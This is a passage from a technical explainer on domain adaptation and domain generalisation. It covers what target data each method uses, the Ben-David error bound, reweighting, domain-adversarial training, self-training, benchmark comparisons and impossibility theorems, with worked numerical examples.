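In Portsmouth, the as-is models detected 67% of COVID-19 cases on average. Resetting the threshold raised this to 79%, and retraining raised it to 80%. In Birmingham, the figures were 71%, 88% and 86%. The threshold mattered less at the other two trusts, and in Bedfordshire the average did not change. Retraining also slightly improved the models' ability to rank infected patients above uninfected ones, raising the AUC by 0.7 to 2 points. Most of the gain in detection therefore came from resetting the threshold, although a lower threshold can also cause more false alarms. Resetting the threshold is still supervised domain adaptation, because it requires target labels.

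Even the as-is models used some target data. Yang and colleagues assumed that a new trust would not have access to the original trust's statistics, because these might be sensitive. They therefore rescaled each measurement using the mean and variance of the new trust's own patients, and filled in missing values with that trust's medians. A hospital could do this before its first COVID-19 case, but it would need records from a number of its patients. Under the table's definitions, this uses unlabelled target inputs, so it is not strict domain generalisation.

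### The number of sources is a separate question

"Single-source" appears so often beside "domain generalisation" that it can sound like another way of saying "no target data". But the number of source domains and access to the target are independent, and all four combinations exist:

- **One source, with target data.** Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues compare methods that train on labelled photographs of house numbers together with unlabelled handwritten digits.
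- **Several sources, with target data.** In the hospital task of Sagawa and colleagues, the learner gets labelled slides from three hospitals and about 600,000 unlabelled image patches from the target hospital.
- **Several sources, no target data.** PACS, a popular benchmark, consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers usually train on three of these styles and test on the fourth.
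- **One source, no target data.** *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025) follows a standard protocol that trains on the PACS photographs alone and tests on the other three styles.

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) specifies one labelled source and a target distribution that is inaccessible during training. Papers on domain generalisation can leave the second condition unstated because their field implies it. In the adaptation literature, however, "single-source" describes transfer from one labelled source to a target whose data the learner has, as Li and colleagues define it.

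The number of sources also depends on what information the learner has about its data. Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, notes that merging several datasets, as ERM does, creates a single source. Ten hospitals count as ten sources only if the method has access to which hospital each scan came from. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, few papers state this assumption.

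In single-source domain generalisation, the learner has one source and no target data, exactly as in ordinary supervised learning. Schmidt distinguishes the two settings by the test, which in domain generalisation deliberately uses a different domain, so they differ in aim.

### One known target or many unknown ones

In domain adaptation, the developer knows which target domain T matters and wants a model h with low risk there:

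minimise over h: ε_T(h).

In domain generalisation, T is unknown. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, define the goal as minimum error on an unseen test domain, which gives the same formula. But nobody can pursue that goal directly without knowing anything about T, so theorists replace it with an assumption about which targets might occur. One approach treats source and target domains as random draws from a distribution Q over domains, and minimises the average risk:

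minimise over h: E[ε_T(h)], where T is a random draw from Q.

The other specifies a set U of possible targets and minimises the risk on the worst of them:

minimise over h: max ε_T(h), where the maximum is over all T in U.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the worst-case version as a contest with an adversary who chooses the domain.

These aims can favour different models. In the colour-and-shape example, suppose that colour usually matches the label in 90% of future domains, as in the source, and usually does not in the other 10%, as in the target.

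- If the developer knows that the model will be used in the target, the best rule reverses the colours, predicting 1 for green objects and 0 for red ones. Its error there is 10%.
- For the lowest average risk, the best rule is the ordinary colour rule. Its average error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, against 25% for the shape rule.
- For the lowest worst-case risk, the best rule is the shape rule, with an error of 25% in both kinds of domain. The colour rule's worst case is 90%.

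A manufacturer that supplies a thousand hospitals might be satisfied with an average error of 18%, even if the model were wrong nine times out of ten at a hundred of them. The worst-case aim seems easier to defend for a medical device, provided that U contains only realistic targets. If U contained every conceivable domain, no model could do better than guessing.

### When target information enters unnoticed

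The table describes the data that a method officially uses, but target information can also reach a model through its developers. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes situations that are new to a system from situations that are new to both the system and its developer, and calls success in the second kind "developer-aware generalization". Several common practices test a system on situations that are new to it but not to its developer.

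**Tuning on target labels.** A developer trains twenty models with different settings on source data alone, then keeps the one that scores best on labelled target data. The developer has used target labels to select the model, though not to train it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this "oracle" selection and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark domain generalisation.

Using a few target labels to choose between models is supervised domain adaptation. Choosing one model out of twenty conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information about the target, but in the colour-and-shape example one bit is enough to choose between the colour rule and the shape rule. With ten labelled target objects, the shape rule would score higher more than 99.9% of the time, and choosing it would raise target accuracy from 10% to 75%.

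Target labels can also influence a model indirectly. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that researchers may use target results to narrow the range of settings before starting a search that appears not to use target data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds that published benchmark scores contain information about the target, and calls the evaluation of domain generalisation contradictory. That seems too strict for a developer who tests a finished model once, since the result can no longer affect the model. It is fair for a benchmark that researchers have used for years to decide which methods to develop further.

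Sagawa and colleagues keep target information out by tuning on labelled slides from a hospital that is neither a source nor the target, but the method then needs labels from four hospitals instead of three.

**Choosing image distortions.** Developers often distort training images at random so that a model learns to ignore the features that vary. If a developer sees that hospital B's slides are pinker than hospital A's and therefore varies the colours in training, unlabelled target inputs have influenced the model, even though no program read them. If the developer instead learns from a textbook, or from comparing several source hospitals, that staining differs between laboratories, no data from hospital B has influenced the model. The code could be identical in both cases, so only a record of how the developer chose the distortions can show which setting applies.

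When Sagawa and colleagues added distortions, including random colour changes that imitate differences in staining, ERM's average accuracy at the target hospital rose from 70.8% to 82.0%. Accuracy varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) develops this approach into a method for designing distortions around known differences between domains.

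Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider such prior knowledge sensible for natural datasets but "off-limits" for artificial ones like Rotated MNIST, whose domains differ only in the angle at which the digits are rotated. The distinction is reasonable, because anyone who rotates the training digits is using full knowledge of how the target domains were made, which no developer has for a real hospital.

**Adjusting inputs before prediction.** *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) presents a method for medical scans that shifts the brightness values of each target image towards those of the source before the model labels it. The paper calls this domain generalisation, which seems right because the method uses nothing from the target except the image being labelled, which any model needs. A practical test of whether a method goes beyond domain generalisation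 is whether its prediction for one patient depends on data from other patients in the target domain. It does in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where the new trust's averages affected every prediction.

By the same test, some of the early theory of domain generalisation used target data. The average-risk formula that Wang, Lan and colleagues take from this work gives the model both the input to label and the distribution of inputs in the domain it comes from. In practice, the model would have to estimate that distribution from a batch of unlabelled target inputs at prediction time. Its parameters stay fixed, but it has the same access to target data as a model in test-time adaptation.

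A developer can adapt a language model to a new task by writing a prompt, without further training. The prompt always includes some information about the target, because it has to describe the task. This description can be more useful than data. For example, "judge by shape and ignore colour" would rule out classifying by colour without a single target example. If the developer rewrites the prompt after reading target inputs, they are using unlabelled target data. If they try several wordings and keep the one that gets the most labelled target examples right, they are using target labels too.

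*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) measured how much such hidden labels improved scores. Researchers had reported that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. Labels used this way are also target labels. Perez and colleagues gave nine models five examples for each of 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces. Prompts chosen using only those five examples scored 5 to 7 points lower on average than prompts chosen with the additional labels. The models were GPT-3 and smaller predecessors, so the gap may differ for current models.

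**Naming the target.** The method in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* receives the target domain's name as text, for example "Night Rainy" for street scenes. It gets no target images or labels, so the four questions have the same answers as for single-source domain generalisation. But the goal is low risk on one known target, as in domain adaptation. Comparing it with a method that must handle any weather would be unfair, even if both were trained on the same images.

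## How domain adaptation uses target data

If hospital B supplies scans without diagnoses, the developer learns what kinds of input the model will meet there, but not which answers are correct. In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues worked out what this is worth by proving an upper bound on the target error of any model h:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ.

The terms on the right are the model's source error, half the divergence between the two input distributions, and the best joint error λ, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach. A developer can estimate the source error from labelled source data and the divergence from unlabelled data, but estimating λ requires target labels.

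### Measuring the divergence without labels

The most thorough way to compare two distributions is to search every possible set of inputs for the one whose probability differs most between them. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this measure because it cannot be estimated accurately from a finite sample for arbitrary distributions, and because it includes differences that would not affect any model the developer might use.

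They compare how often pairs of models disagree instead. Let ε_S(h, h′) be the share of source inputs to which models h and h′ give different answers, and ε_T(h, h′) the share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between the two shares:

d(D_S, D_T) = 2 · max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in the model class.

Disagreements matter because, if some model h* is nearly always right in both domains, another model's error rate is roughly the rate at which it disagrees with h*. The developer can count disagreements without labels by running both models on the same inputs. In the colour-and-shape example, the colour rule and the shape rule disagree on 30% of source objects and 70% of target objects. The difference is 0.4, so the divergence is at least 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

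Checking every pair is impossible for most model classes, but there is a shortcut. Each pair defines a yes-or-no question about an input: do these two models disagree on it? The pair with the largest gap gives the question that best separates source inputs from target inputs. The developer can therefore pool equal numbers of unlabelled inputs from both domains and train a classifier to tell which domain each came from. If the best such classifier is wrong on a fraction e of them, the estimated divergence is

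d = 2(1 − 2e).

The divergence is 0 when a domain classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. At 2, the bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%.

In practice the estimate tends to be too low, because training rarely finds the best domain classifier, and a poor one makes the domains look more alike than they are. The full theorem also adds a correction for the size of the unlabelled samples. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on product reviews with linear classifiers that used 1,600 word features. By their formula, they would need roughly 100 million unlabelled reviews from each domain to bring the correction for these classifiers down to 0.1, and they had fewer than 6,000. They therefore treat the theory as a guide to what matters and don't use it to compute guarantees.

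### Proving the bound

Let h* be the model that reaches the best joint error, so that λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). The proof has three steps.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. Therefore ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. The divergence is twice the largest gap in disagreement rates, so the gap for this particular pair is at most half of it. Therefore ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d.
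3. If the two models disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. Therefore ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Putting these together gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms are λ. (The steps describe labels without noise, but the same inequalities hold for noisy ones.)

Suppose a model has a source error of 5%, the best domain classifier is wrong 45% of the time, and λ is 2%. The divergence is 2(1 − 2 × 0.45) = 0.2, and the bound adds half of it, so the target error is at most 5% + 10% + 2% = 17%. If the domain classifier were wrong only 20% of the time, the bound would rise to 67%. The true target error might still be 5%, because the bound covers the worst case.

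The 2% in this example is an assumption. Estimating λ requires target labels because it involves a target error, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough target labels wouldn't need to adapt a source model. For product reviews, they assume that λ is negligible, since a classifier that gives positive weight to positive words should work for any product. Later theory has mostly not removed this difficulty. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of bounds and marks 16 of them as containing a term that nobody can estimate.

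Leaving λ out of the bound can be badly misleading. In the colour-and-shape example, the best domain classifier predicts "source" when shape and colour indicate the same label and "target" when they conflict. It is wrong 30% of the time, so the divergence is 0.8. For the colour rule, source error plus half the divergence is 10% + 40% = 50%, but its target error is 90%. The best joint model is the shape rule, which has an error of 25% in each domain, so λ is 50% and the full bound is 100%. This bound is true but useless, and the developer could not have discovered that from unlabelled data.

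Every method that relies on unlabelled target data has to make some assumption about the missing labels. Reweighting, feature alignment and self-training each make a different one.

### Reweighting the source examples

Under covariate shift both domains share one labelling function f, so a developer can make the source data stand in for the target by giving each source example the weight w(x) = D_T(x) / D_S(x), known as the density ratio. The weighted source error equals the target error:

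Σ D_S(x) · w(x) · |h(x) − f(x)| = Σ D_T(x) · |h(x) − f(x)| = ε_T(h).

Suppose that 80% of hospital A's patients are under 60 and 20% are older, and that hospital B has the opposite mix. Patients in the same age group are otherwise alike. A younger patient at hospital A gets the weight 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and an older one gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The table compares two models on 100 labelled patients from hospital A.

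| | Errors on 80 younger patients | Errors on 20 older patients | Unweighted error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 4 | 6 | 10% | 25% |
| Model Q | 12 | 3 | 15% | 15% |

Model P looks better at hospital A, but model Q will be better at hospital B. We can tell this from the weights, without any diagnoses from hospital B.

Besides covariate shift, the method assumes overlapping support, meaning that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. If hospital A had never treated an older patient, no weight could replace the missing records. Even with overlap, large weights make the estimate less reliable because a few examples dominate the average. By a standard approximation, the 100 weighted patients here carry about as much information as 31 unweighted ones.

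Estimating the two densities separately is hard for images or text, but a domain classifier can estimate their ratio directly. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of examples from each domain and assigns an input probability p of coming from the target, the input's weight is p / (1 − p). In the example, one in five of the pooled younger patients comes from hospital B, so their weight is again 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

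Reweighting helps most when the model class is too simple to fit all inputs well. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tested it in *SKADA-Bench* on simulated data with a pure covariate shift. With a flexible classifier, accuracy was 88% without adaptation, at most 89% with reweighting, and 92% when the classifier was trained on labelled target data. With a linear classifier, the gains from reweighting were significant. A flexible model can learn the right answer for each kind of input separately, so changing how much each kind counts makes little difference.

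### Making the domains indistinguishable

A developer can make source and target inputs look alike by changing the features that the model sees, instead of changing the weights of the examples. This lowers the divergence term in the bound, but the features must still contain enough information to predict the label. An early experiment in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, illustrates both requirements. They trained a model to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in financial news and then tested it on biomedical abstracts.

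| Features | Training loss | Estimated divergence | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.80 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations of them | 0.254 | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.21 | 21.6% |

With the original three million features, a classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart about 95% of the time. Random combinations of these features hid the difference between the domains, but also much of the difference between parts of speech. Structural correspondence learning describes each feature by how often it occurs with "pivot" features common in both domains. This kept both the loss and the divergence low and gave the lowest target error.

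Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the same trade-off into a training procedure. Their network, usually called DANN, has three parts:

- a feature extractor, which turns each input into a list of numbers;
- a label predictor, which predicts the class from those features;
- a domain classifier, which predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target.

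Labelled source examples train the label predictor, and inputs from both domains train the domain classifier. The overall objective is

E = (label loss on source) − γ · (domain loss on source + domain loss on target),

where each loss is an average and γ sets the strength of the adaptation. (The paper writes γ as λ, but it has nothing to do with the best joint error.) The feature extractor and label predictor change so as to make E smaller, while the domain classifier changes so as to make E larger, which means making its own loss smaller. The two sides therefore compete. The domain classifier looks for any remaining difference between the domains, and the feature extractor tries to remove it without losing what the label predictor needs.

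Standard training software adjusts every part of a network to reduce the loss, which here would make the features of the two domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues solved this by placing a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves data unchanged on the forward pass but multiplies the training signal by a negative number on the way back, so the feature extractor is trained to make the domains harder to tell apart. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier and uses the feature extractor and label predictor.

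In a small demonstration, the source data formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and the target data were the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified some of the target data. A domain-adversarial network of the same size classified the data from both domains correctly, without using any target labels.

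Other methods align the features more simply. CORAL, for instance, penalises differences between the two domains in the features' means and covariances. All of these methods assume that once the features have the same distribution in both domains, they also have the same relation to the label. Unlabelled data cannot confirm this, and in the known counterexamples the distributions match but the relation to the label differs.

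### Self-training

In self-training, the developer trains the model on labelled source data, has it predict labels for the unlabelled target inputs, and then trains it further on those predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. Most versions keep only confident predictions. For example, *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (Tran, Lahni and colleagues, 2026) used pseudo-labels only in the last two of five passes through the data, and only when the model gave its prediction a probability of at least 0.95.

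Sagawa and colleagues compared three versions of self-training. Pseudo-Label updates its predicted labels continually during training. FixMatch does too, but it predicts the label from a mildly distorted copy of an image and trains the model to predict the same label for a heavily distorted copy. Noisy Student first trains a teacher model fully on the source data, uses it to label the target data, trains a student model on both sets, and repeats the process with the student as the new teacher.

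These methods assume that the first model's confident answers are mostly right in the target. If so, further training can spread correct answers from easy target inputs to harder ones, but otherwise it makes the model more confident in its mistakes. In the colour-and-shape example, a model fitted perfectly to the source gives 96.4% probability to label 1 for round, red objects and to label 0 for square, green ones, so both pass a threshold of 0.95. Three quarters of those pseudo-labels are wrong in the target. The other objects get only 75% confidence and are left out. FixMatch and Noisy Student also assume that the distortions don't change the correct label, which is plausible for a photograph but harder to ensure for a molecule.

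### Adding a few target labels

A new email user might mark a few messages as spam. The developer then has a small sample from the right domain and a large one from the wrong domain. Ben-David and colleagues propose training a model to minimise a weighted mix of the two average errors:

α · (error on target examples) + (1 − α) · (error on source examples).

Training uses only target data when the weight α is 1 and only source data when it is 0. If α equals the fraction of training examples that come from the target, every example counts equally.

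The best weight α balances two kinds of error. Relying heavily on a small target sample adds random error, which is lowest when every example counts equally. Relying on the source adds a bias that depends on A, the sum of half the divergence and λ, and more source data does not remove it. Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound on the target error that includes both effects and found the α that minimises it.

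Using values close to those in their review data, they set the complexity of the model class to 1,601 and A to 0.715. Once the developer has about 1,601 / 0.715² ≈ 3,130 labelled target examples, the best α is 1, and even unlimited source data would only make the bound worse. With fewer target examples, their formula gives intermediate weights:

| Labelled target examples | Labelled source examples | Target's share of the data | Best α |
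|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 20% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 |

In the first row, each target example counts almost four times as much as a source example. A source closer to the target would lower A and raise the number of target examples at which the source stops being useful. If A were half as large, that number would be about 12,500.

Ben-David and colleagues checked this on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. The weights that minimised a simplified version of the bound also gave low test error, although the bound itself was far too high to predict that error. More distant sources led to higher error, and with enough clothing reviews it was best to ignore the other products. Choosing the weight this way still involves guessing λ. A developer could instead set aside some labelled target examples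 and use them to compare several weights.

### Gains in fair comparisons

In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues ran more than 600 experiments to test whether unlabelled data helped on eight of the WILDS datasets. Where the dataset allowed it, they tuned every method on labelled data from domains that were neither source nor target. They also trained ERM with the same image distortions as the other methods. The table shows three of the datasets, which illustrate the range of results. SwAV first learns from unlabelled images by assigning different views of the same image to similar clusters, then trains on the labelled source. The last row shows ERM trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" data.

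| Method | Tumour slides, new hospital: accuracy | Satellite images, worst region: accuracy | Product reviews, 10th-percentile reviewer: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no unlabelled data | 82.0% | 34.8% | 54.2% |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% | 53.3% |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% | 53.3% |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% | 33.7% | 52.3% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | – |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | – |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% | – |
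| ERM with the extra labels | – | 58.7% | 56.4% |

Only the tumour slides and satellite images showed clear gains, and only with Noisy Student and SwAV. On the satellite images, Noisy Student improved results by 3 points, while using true labels improved them by almost 24. None of the methods beat ERM at predicting molecular properties, and DANN lowered average precision on that task from 28.3% to 20.4%.

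All the methods except CORAL beat ERM when Sagawa and colleagues tried them on a standard benchmark that goes from photographs to sketches, so a faulty implementation doesn't explain the results above. Success on that kind of benchmark is evidently a poor guide to performance on hospital or satellite data. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch did worse than Noisy Student because it updates its pseudo-labels continually from the start of training, before the model is reliable.

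*SKADA-Bench* is a broader comparison with stricter tuning rules. Lalou and colleagues ran 20 methods that work on fixed features, plus several deep networks, on images, text, tables and brain signals. The eight real datasets gave 51 source-target pairs. For every method, they chose the settings without target labels and measured accuracy on held-out target examples. Target labels still had some influence, because they picked the score used to choose each method's settings by its average target accuracy across the real datasets. The results therefore slightly overstate how well adaptation works.

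The best fixed-feature method, linear optimal transport, was also one of the simplest. It shifts, stretches and rotates the source data so that their mean and covariance match the target's. Averaged over the eight datasets, accuracy was 65% with no adaptation, 71% with this method and 87% with training on labelled target data, so it closed about a quarter of the gap. Most of the gain came from two datasets. On one of them, where the task is to classify newsgroup posts, accuracy rose from 59% to 82%. Accuracy did not change on Amazon reviews or phishing websites.

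Deep networks did better on images. Across three image datasets, average accuracy was 73% without adaptation, 76% with DANN and 81% with the best method, which trains the network not to split its predicted probability between classes on target inputs. Training on labelled target data gave 92%. On brain signals, DANN lowered accuracy from 54% to 41%.

The simulated datasets help explain why results vary so much. When the inputs in each class had shifted, a method that maps source examples onto target examples raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, as high as the accuracy from training on target labels. When only the class frequencies had changed, the same method lowered accuracy from 85% to 60%, because it mapped examples of one class onto examples of another. Unlabelled data alone may not show which change has occurred.

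*MASH-Bench* (2026), a small comparison of methods for classifying mass-shooting risk using records from four data sources, found a similar trade-off. Without adaptation, the classifier detected none of the highest-risk cases in the hardest source. DANN detected 28% of them on average, but its median detection rate across all four sources was 65%, compared with 82% without adaptation. Reweighting and CORAL detected none in the hardest source and did worse on the other three.

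### Choosing a method without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings to choose, such as γ in DANN, and a wrong choice can reduce performance by more than the method improves it. *SIMSHIFT* (2025) reports that several studies have found these choices often matter more than the method. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) explains that the settings are hard to choose because source error doesn't reliably predict target error after a shift, and a developer who had target labels could use them for training instead.

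Researchers have therefore devised scores that need no target labels. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes importance weighting, which weights the model's loss on each held-out source example by a domain classifier's estimate that the example belongs to the target. Circular validation adapts a model from source to target, uses its predictions as labels to adapt back to the source, and checks how many of the original source labels it recovers. Lalou and colleagues measured how well six such scores correlated with true target accuracy. The correlation was 0.71 for circular validation and 0.56 for importance weighting, but almost zero for three others. Some methods lost up to 10 points of accuracy when they were tuned with a label-free score instead of target labels.

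The best recent evidence on how much accuracy is lost by selecting models without target labels comes from medical imaging. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) applied ten adaptation algorithms to seven transfers between datasets of brain scans or chest X-rays, saving 1,350 candidate models for each transfer. Choosing among the candidates with target labels gave an average accuracy of 90.8%, while the best existing label-free score gave 81.5%. Their own method reached 84.5% by picking the candidate that agreed most with a consensus built from the predictions of models that several scores recommend.

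The 90.8% is somewhat too high, because the same target labels were used to choose the model and to measure its accuracy. Even so, a gap of 6 to 9 points is as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to adaptation. Xiong and colleagues also didn't report results for a model without adaptation, so their results show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a model badly, but not how much is gained by adapting.

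*Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that, in one of its comparisons, the score for every rival method is the best accuracy it reached, as judged by target labels. A hospital without those labels can't pick out the best result this way, so it should expect lower accuracy than the published scores.

Better starting models also raise the scores. *COSMO* (2026) uses CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, and reports 88.4% on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. The best deep method in *SKADA-Bench* reached 66% on the same benchmark with an older network. Most of the gap probably comes from the starting model, since *COSMO* is only 1.3 points ahead of the strongest rival that used the same version of CLIP and had access to source data. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024)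 found in a controlled comparison that the benefits of adaptation shrink as the underlying network improves.

Tran and colleagues found the same in text, and also a case where adaptation made the result worse. They kept several pretrained language models fixed and trained a small classifier on top to tell positive from negative reviews of products and restaurants. On film reviews, no adaptation method meaningfully improved the result. On financial news, the smallest of three general-purpose models from the Qwen3 family scored 0.31 without adaptation and 0.64 with two alignment methods combined, on a scale where 1 is perfect. FinBERT, a model already trained on financial text, scored 0.90 without adaptation, and DANN reduced this to 0.80. The financial test had only 93 examples and most results come from a single training run, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, a developer should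 always test the unadapted model too, which requires at least a few labelled target examples.

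## When target data are not enough

A developer can sometimes learn from a few labelled target examples what no number of unlabelled ones would reveal. In the colour-and-shape example, shape and colour indicate the same label for 70% of source objects. Suppose a developer collects a million unlabelled target objects and finds that the two features agree on only 30% of them, though half the objects are still round and half are still red.

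Colour may have reversed, so that it matches the label 10% of the time instead of 90%, while shape still matches 75% of the time. The features would then agree on 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30% of objects. Or colour may still be 90% reliable and shape may have reversed, from 75% to 25%. Agreement would again be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%.

| Object | Share of either target | Chance of label 1 if colour reversed | Chance of label 1 if shape reversed |
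|---|---|---|---|
| Round, red | 15% | 25% | 75% |
| Round, green | 35% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Square, red | 35% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Square, green | 15% | 75% | 25% |

Both targets contain every kind of object equally often, so an algorithm cannot tell them apart from unlabelled data. In each row the two chances add up to 100%, so any classifier's accuracies on the two targets also add up to 100%. The shape rule scores 75% if colour reversed and 25% if shape reversed, while the colour rule scores 10% and 90% respectively. An adaptation algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot guarantee better than 50% accuracy on both.

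Outside knowledge can help. A developer who is 90% sure that colour is the feature that reversed can predict 1 for green objects and expect an accuracy of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, although nothing in the data supports the developer's 90% confidence.

A few target labels are usually enough to tell whether colour or shape reversed. Suppose the developer labels ten target objects and counts how many have the colour that goes with their label. The expected count is one if colour reversed and nine if shape did. If colour reversed, the chance of counting six or more is about 0.015%, and the chance of a five-all tie is 0.15%. The chances of an error or a tie are the same if shape reversed, so the majority gives the right answer 99.8% of the time. A single label would give it 90% of the time. Ten labels are enough because the developer is choosing between only two possibilities. They would be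 too few to estimate the chance of label 1 for each kind of object, since on average only 1.5 of the ten would be round and red.

### Perfect alignment, wrong answers

Aligning the features of the two domains does not remove this ambiguity, and it can rule out a perfect solution that existed before alignment. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A model that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, makes no mistakes in either domain.

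Now suppose a feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than chance, and a label predictor can still classify the source perfectly. A domain-adversarial network aims for exactly this. But the source features have label 1 above 0.5, while the target features have label 1 below 0.5. Any answer that is right in one domain is wrong in the other, so for every model h that uses these features,

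ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1.

A model with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

The result is consistent with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, in which the target error is at most the source error plus half the divergence plus λ. For models that output 1 on some interval, the divergence with the original inputs is 2, because the two ranges do not overlap, and λ is 0. After alignment, the divergence is 0 and λ is 1. The bound for a model with no source errors is therefore 100% in both cases. Alignment has only moved the problem from the divergence, which the developer can measure, to λ, which they can't.

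An extractor that replaced each target input x with 2 − x instead of x − 1 would match the features just as well, and a model that was perfect on the source would also be perfect on the target. Unlabelled data give no reason to prefer one extractor to the other.

If the label frequencies differ between domains, every extractor that aligns the features perfectly causes errors. Zhao and colleagues prove that

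ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²,

provided the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the source and target distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose that 10% of hospital A's patients have a disease and 50% of hospital B's do. The distance between the label distributions is 0.383, so with perfectly aligned features the two errors add up to at least ½ × 0.383² = 7.3%.

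A simpler argument gives a much higher figure. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the model must diagnose the disease in the same share of patients at both. If that share is 10%, the model misdiagnoses at least 40% of hospital B's patients, and if it is 50%, at least 40% of hospital A's. Whatever the share, the two hospitals' error rates add up to at least 40%, even if a model without alignment could have diagnosed everyone correctly.

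Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images with different proportions of each digit. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose rapidly within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. We would expect this from the theorem, although other differences between the image sets could also contribute. A developer without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and would not know when to stop training.

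### Impossibility theorems

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid these failures? Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make adaptation possible: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, because they make the bound on the target error low. But they proved that covariate shift cannot replace either one:

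- Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough.
- Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough.

Redko and colleagues give the full statements. In both cases, there are source and target distributions for which every algorithm fails under some labelling function. Failure means a target error of at least 50% at least half the time, however much labelled source data and unlabelled target data the algorithm receives.

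Threshold models can illustrate both results. These models output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. For a large divergence, suppose that all source inputs lie between 0 and 0.5 and have label 1, while all target inputs lie between 0.6 and 1. Thresholds of 0.55 and 1 both fit the source perfectly but predict opposite labels for every target input. Whichever threshold's predictions are right, covariate shift holds and λ is 0.

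An example with a large λ has 1,000 points in a row. The odd-numbered points form the source and have label 0, and the even-numbered points form the target and have label 1. Any two threshold models disagree on a run of consecutive points, which contains almost equal numbers of odd and even ones, so the divergence is at most 0.004. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point belongs to both domains. But the only threshold model that is perfect on the source predicts 0 everywhere, so it misclassifies every target point. If the even points had label 0, the same model would have been perfect on the target too, and the developer would have seen the same data.

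Reweighting the source examples does not solve the problem either. Suppose that source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and that target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training produces a threshold model that predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it has a source error of 10% and predicts 0 throughout the target. Reweighting uses only the source examples above 0.9, so the resulting model predicts 1 there. The training data are the same whether the target labels match the source labels or are all 0, but reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to 0 in the first case and raises it from 0 to 100% in the second.

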